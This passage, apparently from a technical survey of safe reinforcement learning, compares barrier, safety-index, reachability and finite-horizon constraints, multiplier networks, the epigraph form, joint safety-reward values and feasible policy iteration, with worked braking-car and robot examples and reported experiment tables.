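- The plan must keep the car at least 1 m away for ever.
- The plan must keep the car at least 2 m away for ever.

At 10 m/s, the initially feasible region shrinks with each constraint, starting at 5.5 m under the first, 6.5 m under the second and 7.5 m under the third. Under the first constraint, no moving car is endlessly feasible, because the optimiser may choose a plan that stops at 0.5 m, where the constraint fails. Under the second, every car at least 6.5 m away is endlessly feasible, because any permitted plan stays permitted. Under the third, the minimum distance for endless feasibility rises to 7.5 m. Tightening the constraint therefore enlarges the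 endlessly feasible region at first, because it removes plans that lead to a violation, but tightening it further shrinks the region, because it excludes states that were already endlessly feasible.

### Constraining one state or two

A feasibility function F can make the initially feasible region equal to the endlessly feasible region. The designer can apply F to the policy being optimised or to a fixed earlier policy.

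The constraint here is F(x₀) ≤ 0, where F is evaluated for the policy being optimised. A state is initially feasible if some policy has F ≤ 0 there, which is also the condition for belonging to the maximum feasible region. After one step under that policy, F is still at most 0, so the next problem also has a solution. The initially feasible region and the region where the problem continues to have a solution at every later step therefore both equal the maximum feasible region.

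Yu and colleagues use this form with the reachability function. They prove that any policy satisfying their constraint has the maximum feasible region if training starts from every part of that region. Zhang and colleagues still used the same form in 2026, with the cost value function as their example.

F has the drawback of changing whenever the policy does. Yang and colleagues note that algorithms usually approximate F by reweighting trajectories from another policy. An untrained policy may also be far from satisfying the constraint. In *Feasible Policy Iteration*, Yang and colleagues criticise methods that enforce a fixed constraint throughout training, because early on these methods may have to ignore reward and only reduce violations.

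The optimiser can be given the constraint F(x₀) ≤ 0 and F(x₁) ≤ 0, where F belongs to a fixed earlier policy πₖ. It can evaluate F once and then only has to choose an action that keeps the next state in πₖ's region. From any state in that region, a solution always exists because πₖ's own action is one. Both regions equal the region of πₖ, which may be much smaller than the maximum.

If πₖ brakes at half strength, its region at 10 m/s starts at 10.5 m. A new policy may coast from 11.5 m, but at 10.5 m it must brake at half strength or harder, so it cannot use the 5 m between there and the maximum region's boundary. If the new policy starts inside πₖ's region, it never leaves, and every state there satisfies the real constraint. The new policy's region therefore contains all of πₖ's region. To enlarge the region, an algorithm must also improve the policy's actions outside πₖ's region.

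### The braking experiments

Yang and colleagues tested four virtual-time constraints on the braking car, with predictive control and with reinforcement learning:

- **Finite horizon:** d ≥ 0 now and for the next n steps.
- **Barrier:** B = −d + kv², with B(x₀) ≤ 0 and B(x₁) ≤ 0.9B(x₀).
- **Safety index:** φ = 0.12 − dᵖ + kv, with φ(x₀) ≤ 0 and φ(x₁) ≤ 0.
- **Reachability:** F = −d + v²/20, with F(x₀) ≤ 0 and F(x₁) ≤ 0. This F belongs to a policy that always brakes fully.

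The predictive controller minimised braking effort over ten steps, without discounting. The learner used an infinite horizon with γ = 0.99 and separate policy and value networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Yang and colleagues mapped the regions by running an episode from every state they plotted.

With a short finite horizon such as n = 2, the predictive controller crashed from some states inside the maximum region, while other states satisfied the constraint even though a crash from them was inevitable. As n grew, the controller's endlessly feasible region expanded and the initially feasible region shrank. At n = 10, both were almost the same as the maximum region.

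The table gives the boundary of the zero-sublevel set at 10 m/s for each of the other constraints, calculated from the constraint's formula. It also gives the regions that Yang and colleagues found for the predictive controller.

| Constraint | Boundary at 10 m/s | Initially and endlessly feasible regions |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, k = 0.5 | 50 m | equal, much smaller than the maximum |
| Barrier, k = 0.05 | 5.0 m | equal, matching the maximum |
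| Index, p = 2, k = 5 | 7.1 m | endlessly feasible region smaller |
| Index, p = 0.5, k = 0.23 | 5.9 m | matching the maximum |
| Reachability | 5.0 m | equal, matching the maximum |

The "maximum" here is the textbook region, d ≥ v²/20, which is slightly too large for a car that moves in steps. Of the three constraints that match it, only the index excludes every state from which the stepped car would crash. Yang and colleagues added the 0.12 to absorb small numerical errors, but the 0.12 and the rounded k together also more than correct for the steps.

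The exponent p determines the shape of the index's boundary. When speed is plotted against distance, the boundary is quadratic for p = 2, a straight line for p = 1 and a square-root curve for p = 0.5. The settings p = 2 and k = 5 break a published design rule for limited brakes. If a car at a distance of 7.08 m and a speed of 10 m/s brakes fully, it reaches 6.08 m and 9 m/s, where φ is about 8. The virtual-time constraint fails there, although the car needs only 4.5 m to stop.

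Yang and colleagues also mapped the learned policies' regions between iterations 10 and 10,000, using n = 10 for the finite horizon, k = 0.05 for the barrier, and p = 0.5 and k = 0.23 for the index. Under all four constraints, the endlessly feasible region grew steadily and was close to the maximum by iteration 10,000. Early in training, the constraints differed in how well they predicted long-term safety:

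- **Finite horizon:** At iteration 10, the initially feasible region was larger than the endlessly feasible one, because some violations came after the tenth predicted step.
- **Barrier:** The two regions were nearly equal throughout. Yang and colleagues attribute a mismatch at iteration 10 to insufficient training.
- **Index and reachability:** The initially feasible region was much larger than the endlessly feasible one at first. A fast car passed as long as it did not leave the set in one step.

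A policy that never brakes will crash from any distance, so neither constraint should accept it. At 10 m/s, it satisfies the reachability constraint at distances of 6 m or more, but the barrier constraint only at 15 m or more. The barrier therefore gives an earlier warning, though it still accepts some states it should not.

### Same region, earlier braking

With k = 0.05, the barrier and the reachability function have the same formula, but the predictive controller brakes earlier under the barrier constraint because it also limits how fast B may rise. At 15 m and 10 m/s, coasting raises B from −10 to −9, which is the largest increase allowed, so the car must brake if it is any closer. Under the reachability constraint, it can coast at that speed from as close as 6 m. The controller also waited until the boundary before braking when it used the safety index.

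The size and shape of a region can be chosen separately from when a safety filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a barrier from an existing invariant set and uses one parameter to set how early the filter intervenes. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes the trade-off for continuous-time barriers, where higher parameter values restrict the controller less but make it more short-sighted.

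Kim found that this short-sightedness can cause collisions. In the obstacle simulations, high-order barriers with gains of 1 or 2 produced no collisions at any speed limit. At a gain of 5, the robot collided in 50–82% of trials. A high gain lets the robot approach quickly, and it may then need to brake harder than it can. Kim adds that a run of trials without collisions does not prove that a setting is valid.

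With this reward, the late-braking policy, which Yang and colleagues call less conservative, is not better over a whole run. From 15.5 m at 10 m/s, coasting to 5.5 m and then braking fully earns about −865 at γ = 0.99, while steady braking at 3⅓ m/s² earns about −289. The predictive controller brakes late because it counts braking effort only over the next second.

Yang and colleagues chose the barrier's rate, κ = 0.1, by experience and did not verify that the barrier was valid. It is invalid at k = 0.05. At speeds of at least 1 m/s, full braking raises B by 0.05 per step, but the constraint allows a rise of only 0.02 at B = −0.2. No action therefore satisfies the constraint within half a metre of the boundary, so the reported match between the initially and endlessly feasible regions can only be approximate. At k = 0.5, the condition fails only below 0.2 m/s.

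### The unicycle

The second test used a unicycle whose four-dimensional state consisted of its position on a plane, its speed and its heading. The unicycle had to move forward while avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 0.5 m. It could accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to 45 degrees per second. Yang and colleagues plotted only the states in which it was heading straight forward at 1 m/s.

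Predictive control under finite-horizon constraints behaved as it had with the car. Short horizons led to collisions, and longer ones enlarged the endlessly feasible region until the initially feasible region nearly matched it. For the barrier, Yang and colleagues used

B = 0.7 − s − kṡ,

where s is the distance from the obstacle's centre and ṡ is its rate of change. The initially and endlessly feasible regions were equal, and both grew as k fell. Some runs that started outside them still avoided the obstacle, because the barrier constraint was stricter than the real one.

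Yang and colleagues had no exact formula for the reachability function, so they trained a network for it together with the policy, using the equation that discounts towards the present margin. After training, the two regions were almost identical. They were much larger than under the barrier and close to those of the long finite horizon, and the plotted trajectories avoided the obstacle. The policy achieved this without solving a long planning problem at every step.

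The comparison shows that a learned function can outperform one hand-designed barrier, but a better barrier might have narrowed the gap. The hand-designed barrier can also accept states that violate the constraint. With k = 0.5, a unicycle 0.45 m from the centre and moving away at 1 m/s has B = −0.25, although it is inside the obstacle. Taking the larger of B and h would exclude such states, but proving that the remaining set is invariant would still require checking that the unicycle can brake and turn sharply enough everywhere on the set's boundary.

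## Optimising reward under the region constraint: multipliers, the epigraph form and joint values

Suppose the optimiser must maximise reward while satisfying F(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state x, where F depends on the policy it is training. These two aims often conflict. The braking car loses less reward when it brakes gently, but then it needs more room to stop. Most algorithms penalise violations, using a multiplier that they adjust during training. Others combine reward and safety in a single value function.

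### A price on violations

A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is such a price. For one starting state, the learner looks for the policy that minimises

−V(x) + λF(x).

If λ is too low, the penalty is too small to stop the policy from violating the constraint, while too high a λ reduces reward by keeping the policy further inside the constraint than necessary. The learner therefore raises λ while F(x) is positive and lowers it, though never below zero, while F(x) is negative.

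Suppose the car starts at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate b until it stops. Without discounting, its total reward is −100b. With the reachability function, F = 50/b + 0.5 − d, where d is the starting distance. The charge plus the lost reward is smallest at b = √(λ/2), up to the brakes' limit of 10 m/s². Each starting distance needs its own multiplier:

| Starting distance | Gentlest safe braking | Multiplier that produces it |
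|---|---|---|
| 4 m | none | none |
| 5.5 m | 10 m/s² | 200 or more |
| 8 m | 6⅔ m/s² | 89 |
| 10.5 m | 5 m/s² | 50 |
| 20.5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 12.5 |

The multiplier also measures how much the constraint lowers the reward. At 8 m, extra room would reduce braking effort at a rate of about 89 per metre.

A single multiplier can enforce only a constraint on the average. Suppose half the cars start at 8 m and half at 13 m, and the average of F must be at most zero. The optimal multiplier is 50, which makes every car brake at 5 m/s². The cars that start at 13 m stop 2.5 m early and those that start at 8 m stop 2.5 m too late, so the average is zero and the constraint holds even though half the cars crash.

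Replacing F with max{F, 0} prevents one car's margin from cancelling another's violation. With exact values, any single multiplier above 200 would then produce the right braking from every feasible distance. But it would also multiply the errors of a learned F by more than 200 at every state. And if just one car started at 4 m, the average violation could never reach zero, so the multiplier would keep rising for every car.

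### A multiplier for each state

A continuous state space has infinitely many starting states, so a program cannot store a separate multiplier for each. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that takes a state and outputs its multiplier λ(x). They also used the multiplier to judge whether a state was feasible. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, positive where the policy only just satisfies it, and infinite where no policy can. In practice, they treated any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

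A state can have a positive multiplier without being near the boundary of the maximum feasible region. The car at 20.5 m has one because the best policy brakes so gently that it uses all the available room.

At an infeasible state, the multiplier keeps growing because F is positive under every policy. For the car at 4 m, F is at least 1.5. If each update adds 0.01F to the multiplier, the multiplier grows by at least 0.015 per update and reaches at least 150 after 10,000 updates. The cost value function is never negative, so with it the same update cannot lower the multiplier at any state, and a multiplier that grows too large stays too large unless the designer tolerates a small positive F.

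### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues combined a multiplier network with the reachability function. For starting states inside the maximum feasible region, their method maximises reward subject to F(x) ≤ 0. For those outside, it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation.

The learner does not know in advance which states are feasible. Yu and colleagues therefore minimise the average of −V(x) + λ(x)F(x) over all starting states, with an upper limit on λ. At infeasible states, λ rises to this limit and the reward term becomes negligible. They prove that as the limit increases, the solution approaches that of the original problem, provided both problems have a unique solution.

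The proof treats the choices at different states as independent, but a neural policy uses the same parameters at every state. A huge multiplier at an infeasible state can therefore distort the policy's actions at feasible ones.

The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The policy takes an action, and the program records the next state, the reward and h.
2. The reward critic Q(x, u), which estimates total reward after action u, moves towards r + γQ(x′, π(x′)).
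3. The reachability critic G(x, u) moves towards its own target, using the equation that discounts towards the present margin.
4. The policy changes its actions to reduce −Q(x, u) + λ(x)G(x, u).
5. The multiplier network raises λ(x) where G is positive and lowers it where G is negative.

The critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. This lets the critics evaluate the current policy before it changes much, and lets the policy adapt to the current multipliers. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the slow multiplier network as recording long-run trends. If some policy made a state feasible during training, that state's multiplier retains this information. Ganai and colleagues add a learned estimate of feasibility, which changes more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier.

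Yu and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum of the constrained problem. The main assumptions are:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every episode ends within a fixed time.
- Some policy the network can represent satisfies the constraint from every feasible starting state.
- The critics, policy and multiplier network are smooth functions of their parameters.
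- The step sizes shrink at suitable rates, and the ratio of each faster step size to the next slower one grows without limit.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all of these. The states and actions were continuous, and the smoothness of neural networks in general is an open question. In their drone experiment, the critics' learning rate fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ and the policy's from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The ratio of the critics' rate to the policy's fell from 5 at the start to 1 at the end instead of growing, although the program updated the policy only once for every four critic updates. The discounted equation's bias towards classifying states as safe is a further gap.

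### The reachability experiments

The first test used a point moving on a line with acceleration limited to ±0.5. Its position and velocity both had to stay between −5 and 5. A point moving outwards at speed 2 needs 4 units to stop. The learned region closely matched a numerical solution for the maximum feasible region, while a predictive controller with a barrier constraint had a smaller feasible region.

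In the second test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle of radius 1 m centred 1 m above the ground while staying at a height between 0.5 and 1.5 m. The top and bottom of the circle were outside these limits. The state had 12 dimensions, each episode lasted up to 360 steps, and Yu and colleagues averaged results over five training runs. Their method reached zero violations and tracked the permitted part of the circle closely. Two other methods earned higher returns but kept violating the limits. One used a single multiplier on average cost, and the other subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward.

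The barrier method also had no violations, but its drone moved almost horizontally. Its constraint was ḣ + 0.1h ≤ 0, so at a height of 1 m the drone could climb no faster than 0.05 m/s. A larger coefficient would have let it move faster, so the result reflects this setting more than barriers in general. The evaluation was also narrow. It used four fixed starting positions, and the drone could stay safe at all of them by hovering.

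The third test used Safety Gym robots that sensed obstacles with simulated laser scanners and received 76 or 112 input values. The reachability method had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were comparable to or better than those of the other constrained methods. It still violated constraints during training, especially early on, because it explores up to the edge of the region. Yu and colleagues therefore claim safety only after convergence.

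### Why the price and the policy oscillate

A multiplier responds to violations only after they occur, and it keeps rising until they stop. By then it may be much too high, which makes the policy overcautious. The multiplier then slowly falls, and the violations return.

Updating a policy and its multiplier together can make both oscillate around the solution. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number p, reward rises by 10 for each unit of p, and the constraint is p ≤ 0. The solution is p = 0 with multiplier λ = 10. Each step subtracts 0.1(λ − 10) from p and, at the same time, adds 0.1p to λ. If p starts above zero, λ is near its peak when p returns to zero, so p overshoots. Every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution, p² + (λ − 10)², by 1.01, so the swings grow. Updating the multiplier more slowly makes the swings longer and their growth more gradual, but does not remove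 them.

Zhang and colleagues identify two ways a multiplier network makes this worse. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous state can also raise it at safe states nearby, because the network generalises. Once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data also contain fewer states near it. The network may then forget a penalty that is still needed, and the policy can return to the hazard.

### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

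In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed changing both the charge and the way the multiplier network learns. For a state with multiplier λ, their charge is

(max{0, λ + ρF}² − λ²) / 2ρ,

where ρ > 0 is a penalty factor. The slope of this charge with respect to F is max{0, λ + ρF}. The effective price therefore rises as soon as F does, without waiting for the next update of λ. In the example with p, setting ρ = 1 makes the swings shrink by about 5% per step on average.

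The other change concerns the multiplier's update. Ordinary gradient ascent adjusts the network's parameters, but the same parameter change can alter the output by very different amounts at different states. Zhang and colleagues first calculate the value each multiplier should have,

λ_target = max{0, λ + ρF},

and then train the network to match it, as in ordinary regression. With λ = 10, ρ = 5 and F = 0.4, the target is 12. In their experiments, the multiplier network received five small gradient steps after every 200 policy updates, so it moved only part of the way to each target. The penalty factor rose by 1% whenever a measure of average violation exceeded 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

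Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the sequence of policies is globally optimal. The proof assumes that the optimiser solves each policy problem exactly, the networks can represent every function exactly, and F is convex in the policy. Convexity means that averaging the actions of two policies never gives a larger F than averaging their F values. Obstacle avoidance violates this because steering left and steering right around a tree can both be safe, but their average steers straight into it. The proof also assumes that the optimal multipliers are finite, so it does not cover starting states from which every policy fails.

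The experiments covered eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with four million steps and five random seeds per task. Zhang and colleagues used the cost value function and relaxed the constraint to F ≤ 0.1. The relaxed constraint allows some distant violations, but it also lets multipliers fall again. They fall slowly because F can be at most 0.1 below the limit.

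Their method had the best overall balance of return and cost after they rescaled each task's results. Ordinary gradient ascent oscillated strongly, whether it trained a single multiplier or a network. A feedback controller for the single multiplier and an earlier augmented method reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return. Feasible policy iteration, which uses different policy updates inside and outside the region, was too cautious on the harder tasks.

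When Zhang and colleagues kept the new quadratic penalty but went back to training the network by gradient ascent instead of regression, the oscillations increased and both return and safety got worse. The regression step therefore improves results beyond what the penalty achieves alone.

The learned multipliers also depended on a robot's speed. As speed increased, they rose around an obstacle, because the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside it, because a faster robot leaves sooner. At high speed, the network trained by gradient ascent gave almost every position a high multiplier.

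### The epigraph form: a budget instead of a price

An upper limit on the task's cost can replace the multiplier on violations. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) applies this approach to robots that must reach a goal region, stay there and avoid unsafe states. Each step has a nonnegative cost ℓ(x), and a lower total is better. The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph, and the method searches for the lowest limit z that is on or above the total cost of some safe policy.

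For each state and budget, the learner finds the policy that minimises

max{largest future h, total future cost − z}.

Let W(x, z) be the smallest value a policy can achieve. If W(x, z) ≤ 0, some policy is safe forever and stays within the budget z. The smallest z for which this holds is therefore the lowest cost of any safe policy, and the policy that achieves it solves the original problem.

The budget becomes part of the state, and each step spends some of it:

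- z′ = z − ℓ(x)
- W(x, z) = min over u of max{h(x), W(x′, z′)}

This is the optimal reachability equation with one extra state variable.

Suppose the braking car starts 8 m from the line at 10 m/s and has only two policies. Full braking uses 1,000 units of braking effort and stops the car 2.5 m before the line. Half braking uses only 500 but takes the car 2.5 m past it.

| Budget z | Full braking: max{−2.5, 1,000 − z} | Half braking: max{2.5, 500 − z} | W |
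|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 400 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 999 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,100 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

W first reaches zero at z = 1,000, so the answer is full braking. From 11 m, half braking is safe with 0.5 m to spare, and the smallest sufficient budget is 500. A budget of 1,100 would be a poor choice from that distance because it would allow both policies, and the learner would pick full braking for its larger margin, wasting 500 units of effort.

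To solve the problem, So and Fan first train one policy and one value network on many random combinations of state and budget. They then freeze both networks and find the smallest acceptable budget for each state in a sample by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. A third network learns to predict this budget, so the robot does not have to search while running.

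When the multiplier λ is large, the violation term dominates the policy's gradient and training can become unstable. Dividing the whole expression by 1 + λ keeps the gradient bounded, but the reward's share of it vanishes as λ grows. The budget z avoids this problem because changing it shifts the cost term without changing its slope. A designer can also usually estimate an upper limit for the total cost more easily than a suitable penalty per unit of violation. However, the policy has to learn how to act under every budget, and an error in the predicted budget can make it unsafe or wasteful.

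The hardest test used a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables. The jet had to settle at an altitude of 50 to 150 feet inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe and the share that reached the target altitude and stayed there.

| Method | Safe | Settled at the target |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for violations | 0% | 91.7% |
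| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| One adaptive multiplier | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Epigraph, budget fixed at 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Epigraph, budget fixed at 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Epigraph, predicted budget | 82.3% | 84.3% |

With the predicted budget, the jet was about as safe as with the adaptive multiplier and settled 70 times as often. It was slightly less safe than with a budget of 1.8, which So and Fan attribute to errors in the predicted budget. Some random starting states may have been infeasible, so even a perfect policy might not have reached 100%. In a test with a hopping robot, the epigraph method was safe in 83.3% of runs and settled in 84.3%, compared with 72.4% and 8.7% for the adaptive multiplier. That test also included Ma, Liu and colleagues' method, which learns a safety index and a policy together and gives each state its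 own penalty weight. Their method was safe in no runs and settled in 8.4%. The jet test included no method with state-dependent multipliers.

### Capping the task value with the safety value

In October 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed an operator that needs neither a multiplier nor a budget. It limits how much value an action can get from reward according to how safe the action is. Rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum R. With the signs used here and without the adversarial disturbances in the full version, the joint value is

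Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{r, −Kh(x)} + γ min{r + max over u′ of Q(x′, u′), −KG(x, u)}.

G is the discounted reachability value of action u under the current policy, and K converts margin into units of reward. When neither limit applies, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, Q(x, u) = r + γ max Q(x′, u′). The policy always takes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.99. If an action eventually takes the car 0.1 m past the line, then with K = 1 its value is at most 0.01 − 0.099 = −0.089. Actions that keep the car safe have values of at least zero, so the policy chooses them instead. But with K = 1, a safe action that leaves a margin of 0.5 m cannot have a value above 0.505, even if its total reward is 100, so the policy would choose actions mainly for their margin. At K = 202 or more, the limit no longer affects this action, and the policy chooses between it and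 other actions with at least as much margin by reward alone.

G and Q depend on each other, because G evaluates the policy that Q produces and Q uses G as its limit. The update of G is a contraction when the policy is fixed, and the update of Q is a contraction when G is fixed. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can switch the preferred action and make G jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update G quickly and Q slowly, so that G can settle before the policy changes much.

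They prove two results for problems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. With a large enough K, once the learner's Q values produce a safe policy with suitable separation between safe and unsafe actions, the idealised learning process keeps the policy safe. With a possibly larger K, the learner also converges to the highest return available to any policy that stays in the maximum feasible region. The second result requires

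K ≥ (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ),

where δ is the smallest margin that these safe policies have at any state in the region. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this is 202 for δ = 0.5 and 10,100 for δ = 0.01. For the braking car, no finite K is enough, because a car parked exactly at the line has no margin. In such cases, Rao and colleagues show that the loss of reward vanishes as K grows, provided that requiring a tiny extra margin costs only a tiny amount of reward.

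Both results assume that learning starts or ends up close enough to these safe Q values, and that G is clearly positive for every action that risks leaving the region. Discounting can break the second assumption by making G negative when the violation is far in the future. The safety result covers the learned policy, not the exploratory actions taken during training.

An exact calculation on a grid of 60,379 states shows how much K matters. A point on a line earned reward for approaching a target beyond a wall it was not allowed to cross. One of the methods compared was a "hard mask", which calculates action values while ignoring safety and then chooses the best safe action. No method violated the constraint.

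| Method | Average return lost compared with the best safe policy |
|---|---|
| Hard mask | 0.301 |
| Filter that switches to the safest action when needed | 0.452 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |

At K = 20,000 the joint value found the best safe policy. At half that K, it did worse than both simpler methods.

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues trained neural networks on 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. They evaluated each method in 1,500 runs per task. The table shows the average return for four of the tasks, with the average safety cost in brackets. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, used here with a single multiplier.

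| Task | Joint value | Safety filter | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant with a speed limit | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |

The joint method's highest average cost on any of the 11 tasks was 0.03, on the hopper. It got more reward than the safety filter on ten of the tasks, and the two were almost equal on the inverted pendulum. On the four tasks shown, whenever a multiplier method got more reward than the joint method, it also had more violations. The comparison did not include multiplier networks or the epigraph form.

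The finite-state guarantee does not hold for these networks, whose approximation errors can break the invariance of the safe set. A large K can also make training numerically unstable, so Rao and colleagues recommend tuning K to the highest value that works in practice, which may be lower than the theory requires.

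## Updating the policy differently inside and outside the region

Multipliers, budgets and joint values all combine reward and safety at every state. Feasible policy iteration, which Yang and colleagues first posted in 2023, instead optimizes for reward only at states that the current policy already keeps safe. At all other states, it optimizes only for safety.

### The algorithm

Feasible policy iteration adds to ordinary policy iteration a step that finds the region. Starting from any policy π, each iteration does the following:

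1. **Evaluate the reward.** Compute V, the total discounted reward of π from every state.
2. **Identify the region.** Compute F for π. Its zero-sublevel set is the current feasible region X.
3. **Improve the policy.** At each state inside X, choose the action with the highest r + γV(x′) among those that keep x′ in X. At each state outside X, choose the action that leads to the lowest F.

With the constraint decay function, the action that leads to the lowest F(x′) delays the first violation longest, assuming the agent follows the old policy after that action.

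### Two iterations on a grid

The 28-state cart from the pruning example moves at each step, then either keeps its speed or brakes, which lowers its speed by 1. Let each braking step give a reward of −1, let γ = 0.9, and let F be the constraint decay function. The initial policy never brakes, so its region contains only the seven states in which the cart is stationary.

In the first iteration, there is nothing to improve inside the region. Outside it, the algorithm compares braking with coasting. At distance 3 and speed 2, braking leads to distance 1 and speed 1, from which a coasting cart crosses the line in two steps, so F = 0.81. Coasting leads to distance 1 and speed 2, from which the cart crosses in one step, so F = 0.9. The new policy therefore brakes in this state. At distance 6 and speed 3, both actions lead to F = 0.81, and we let the policy keep coasting in a tie.

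| Speed | Region at the start | After one iteration | After two iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all distances | all distances | all distances |
| 1 | none | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| 2 | none | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| 3 | none | none | 6 |
| Number of states | 7 | 17 | 18 |

In the second iteration, braking from distance 6 and speed 3 leads to distance 3 and speed 2, which is now in the region. The policy switches to braking there, and the region reaches its maximum of 18 states.

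The same iteration also improves the reward. From distance 6 and speed 2, the old policy braked on the first two steps, for a value of −1.9. Coasting for one step keeps the cart in the region and delays the penalty for braking, so the new policy coasts, which raises the value to about −1.63. At distance 4 and speed 2, coasting would also improve the reward, but it would take the cart out of the region, so the cart has to brake. A third iteration leaves the policy unchanged.

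Reward can fall at states outside the region. At distance 3 and speed 2, the policy that never brakes has a value of 0, the highest possible. After one iteration, the value there falls to −1.9, and the cart no longer crashes.

### Why F never rises

As shown earlier, the region cannot shrink if the new policy never leaves X. Yang and colleagues prove the stronger claim that F does not rise at any state. Let R be the old policy's operator, R′ the new policy's, and R* the optimal one, which takes the lowest result over all policies. Assume again that F is never negative.

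1. Inside X, the new action leads to a state where F = 0, the lowest possible value. Outside X, the new action minimises F directly. So R′F = R*F at every state.
2. The old policy is one of the policies that R* considers, so R*F ≤ RF = F. Hence R′F ≤ F.
3. R′ is monotone. Applying it to both sides gives R′R′F ≤ R′F ≤ F, and the same holds however often we repeat it.
4. R′ is a contraction, so the repeated applications converge to the new policy's function F′. Therefore F′ ≤ R*F ≤ F at every state.

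The last line also bounds the speed of convergence. Each iteration lowers F at least as far as one application of R*, a contraction with fixed point F*. After k iterations, the largest gap between F and F* is therefore at most γᵏ times its initial value.

For the constraint decay function, this bound implies that the region reaches its maximum after at most n iterations in a problem with n states. The initial gap is at most 1, so the gap after k iterations is at most γᵏ. Suppose that after k iterations some state in the maximum feasible region is still outside the policy's region, with its first violation N steps away. Then F* = 0 and F = γᴺ at that state, so γᴺ ≤ γᵏ and N is at least k. A fixed policy that ever violates the constraint does so within n − 1 steps, because after that its trajectory repeats, so k is at most n − 1.

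### What the reward result covers

The guarantee for reward is weaker. Yang and colleagues prove that the value converges at the same geometric rate, but they guarantee only that its limit is at least the best value achievable by policies that never leave the starting region. For the cart that never brakes, the starting region contains no moving carts, so the result gives no reward guarantee for them.

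Yang and colleagues answer that any later policy can be treated as the starting one. The guarantee covers 17 states of the grid if the starting policy is taken from the end of the first iteration, and all 18 if it is taken from the end of the second. In the second case, the best value within the region is the best that any policy with the maximum region can achieve. If the region stops growing too early, for example because of errors in F, the reward may stay below this optimum.

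The proofs assume deterministic dynamics, finitely many states and actions, and exact updates of V, F and the policy at every state. A single error in F can invalidate the result. If the program wrongly counted the state with distance 2 and speed 2 as feasible, a cart at distance 4 and speed 2 could coast into it, and the region would lose states it had already gained.

### The neural version

For continuous problems, Yang and colleagues combined the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards randomness in the policy's actions. Two networks estimate the reward value Q(x, u), one represents the policy, and one estimates the constraint decay value G(x, u) of taking action u. The network for G uses the sigmoid output, cross-entropy loss and feasibility threshold p = 0.1 described earlier.

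At γ = 0.99, this threshold counts every state whose first violation is more than 229 steps away as feasible, even if G is perfect. Suppose the policy lets a car 3 m from the obstacle roll towards it at 0.1 m/s without braking. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car covers 1 cm per step and crosses the line at step 301, so its value is about 0.05 and the program counts the state as feasible. Once the car is less than 2.29 m away, the value exceeds 0.1 and training starts to favour braking. The delay does no harm because this car can stop almost at once. But 229 steps last about 23 seconds, so the same threshold would be dangerous for a ship that needs minutes to stop.

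Leaving out SAC's randomness term, the policy minimises

- inside the estimated region: −Q(x, u) − (1/t) log(0.1 − G(x, u))
- outside it: G(x, u).

The logarithmic term is a barrier that grows without limit as G approaches 0.1, which keeps the policy away from the boundary. The weight t starts at 1 and increases by 10% every 10,000 updates. It exceeds 100 after 49 increases, and the barrier then matters only very close to the boundary.

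Yang and colleagues chose this approach over a multiplier because its intermediate solutions satisfy the constraint for any t. This holds for exact solutions, but a finite gradient step can jump past the barrier. The objective also changes abruptly at the threshold. It includes reward at G = 0.099 but not at G = 0.101, so a small error in G can switch the objective.

### Twelve tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds, four classic control tasks and four robot navigation tasks from Safety Gym. In one grid world, the program had to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner. Using tables instead of networks, feasible policy iteration quickly reached zero violations and the best possible return in all four grid worlds. A version with a multiplier learned more slowly and oscillated, whereas feasible policy iteration excludes a bad action as soon as F identifies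 it.

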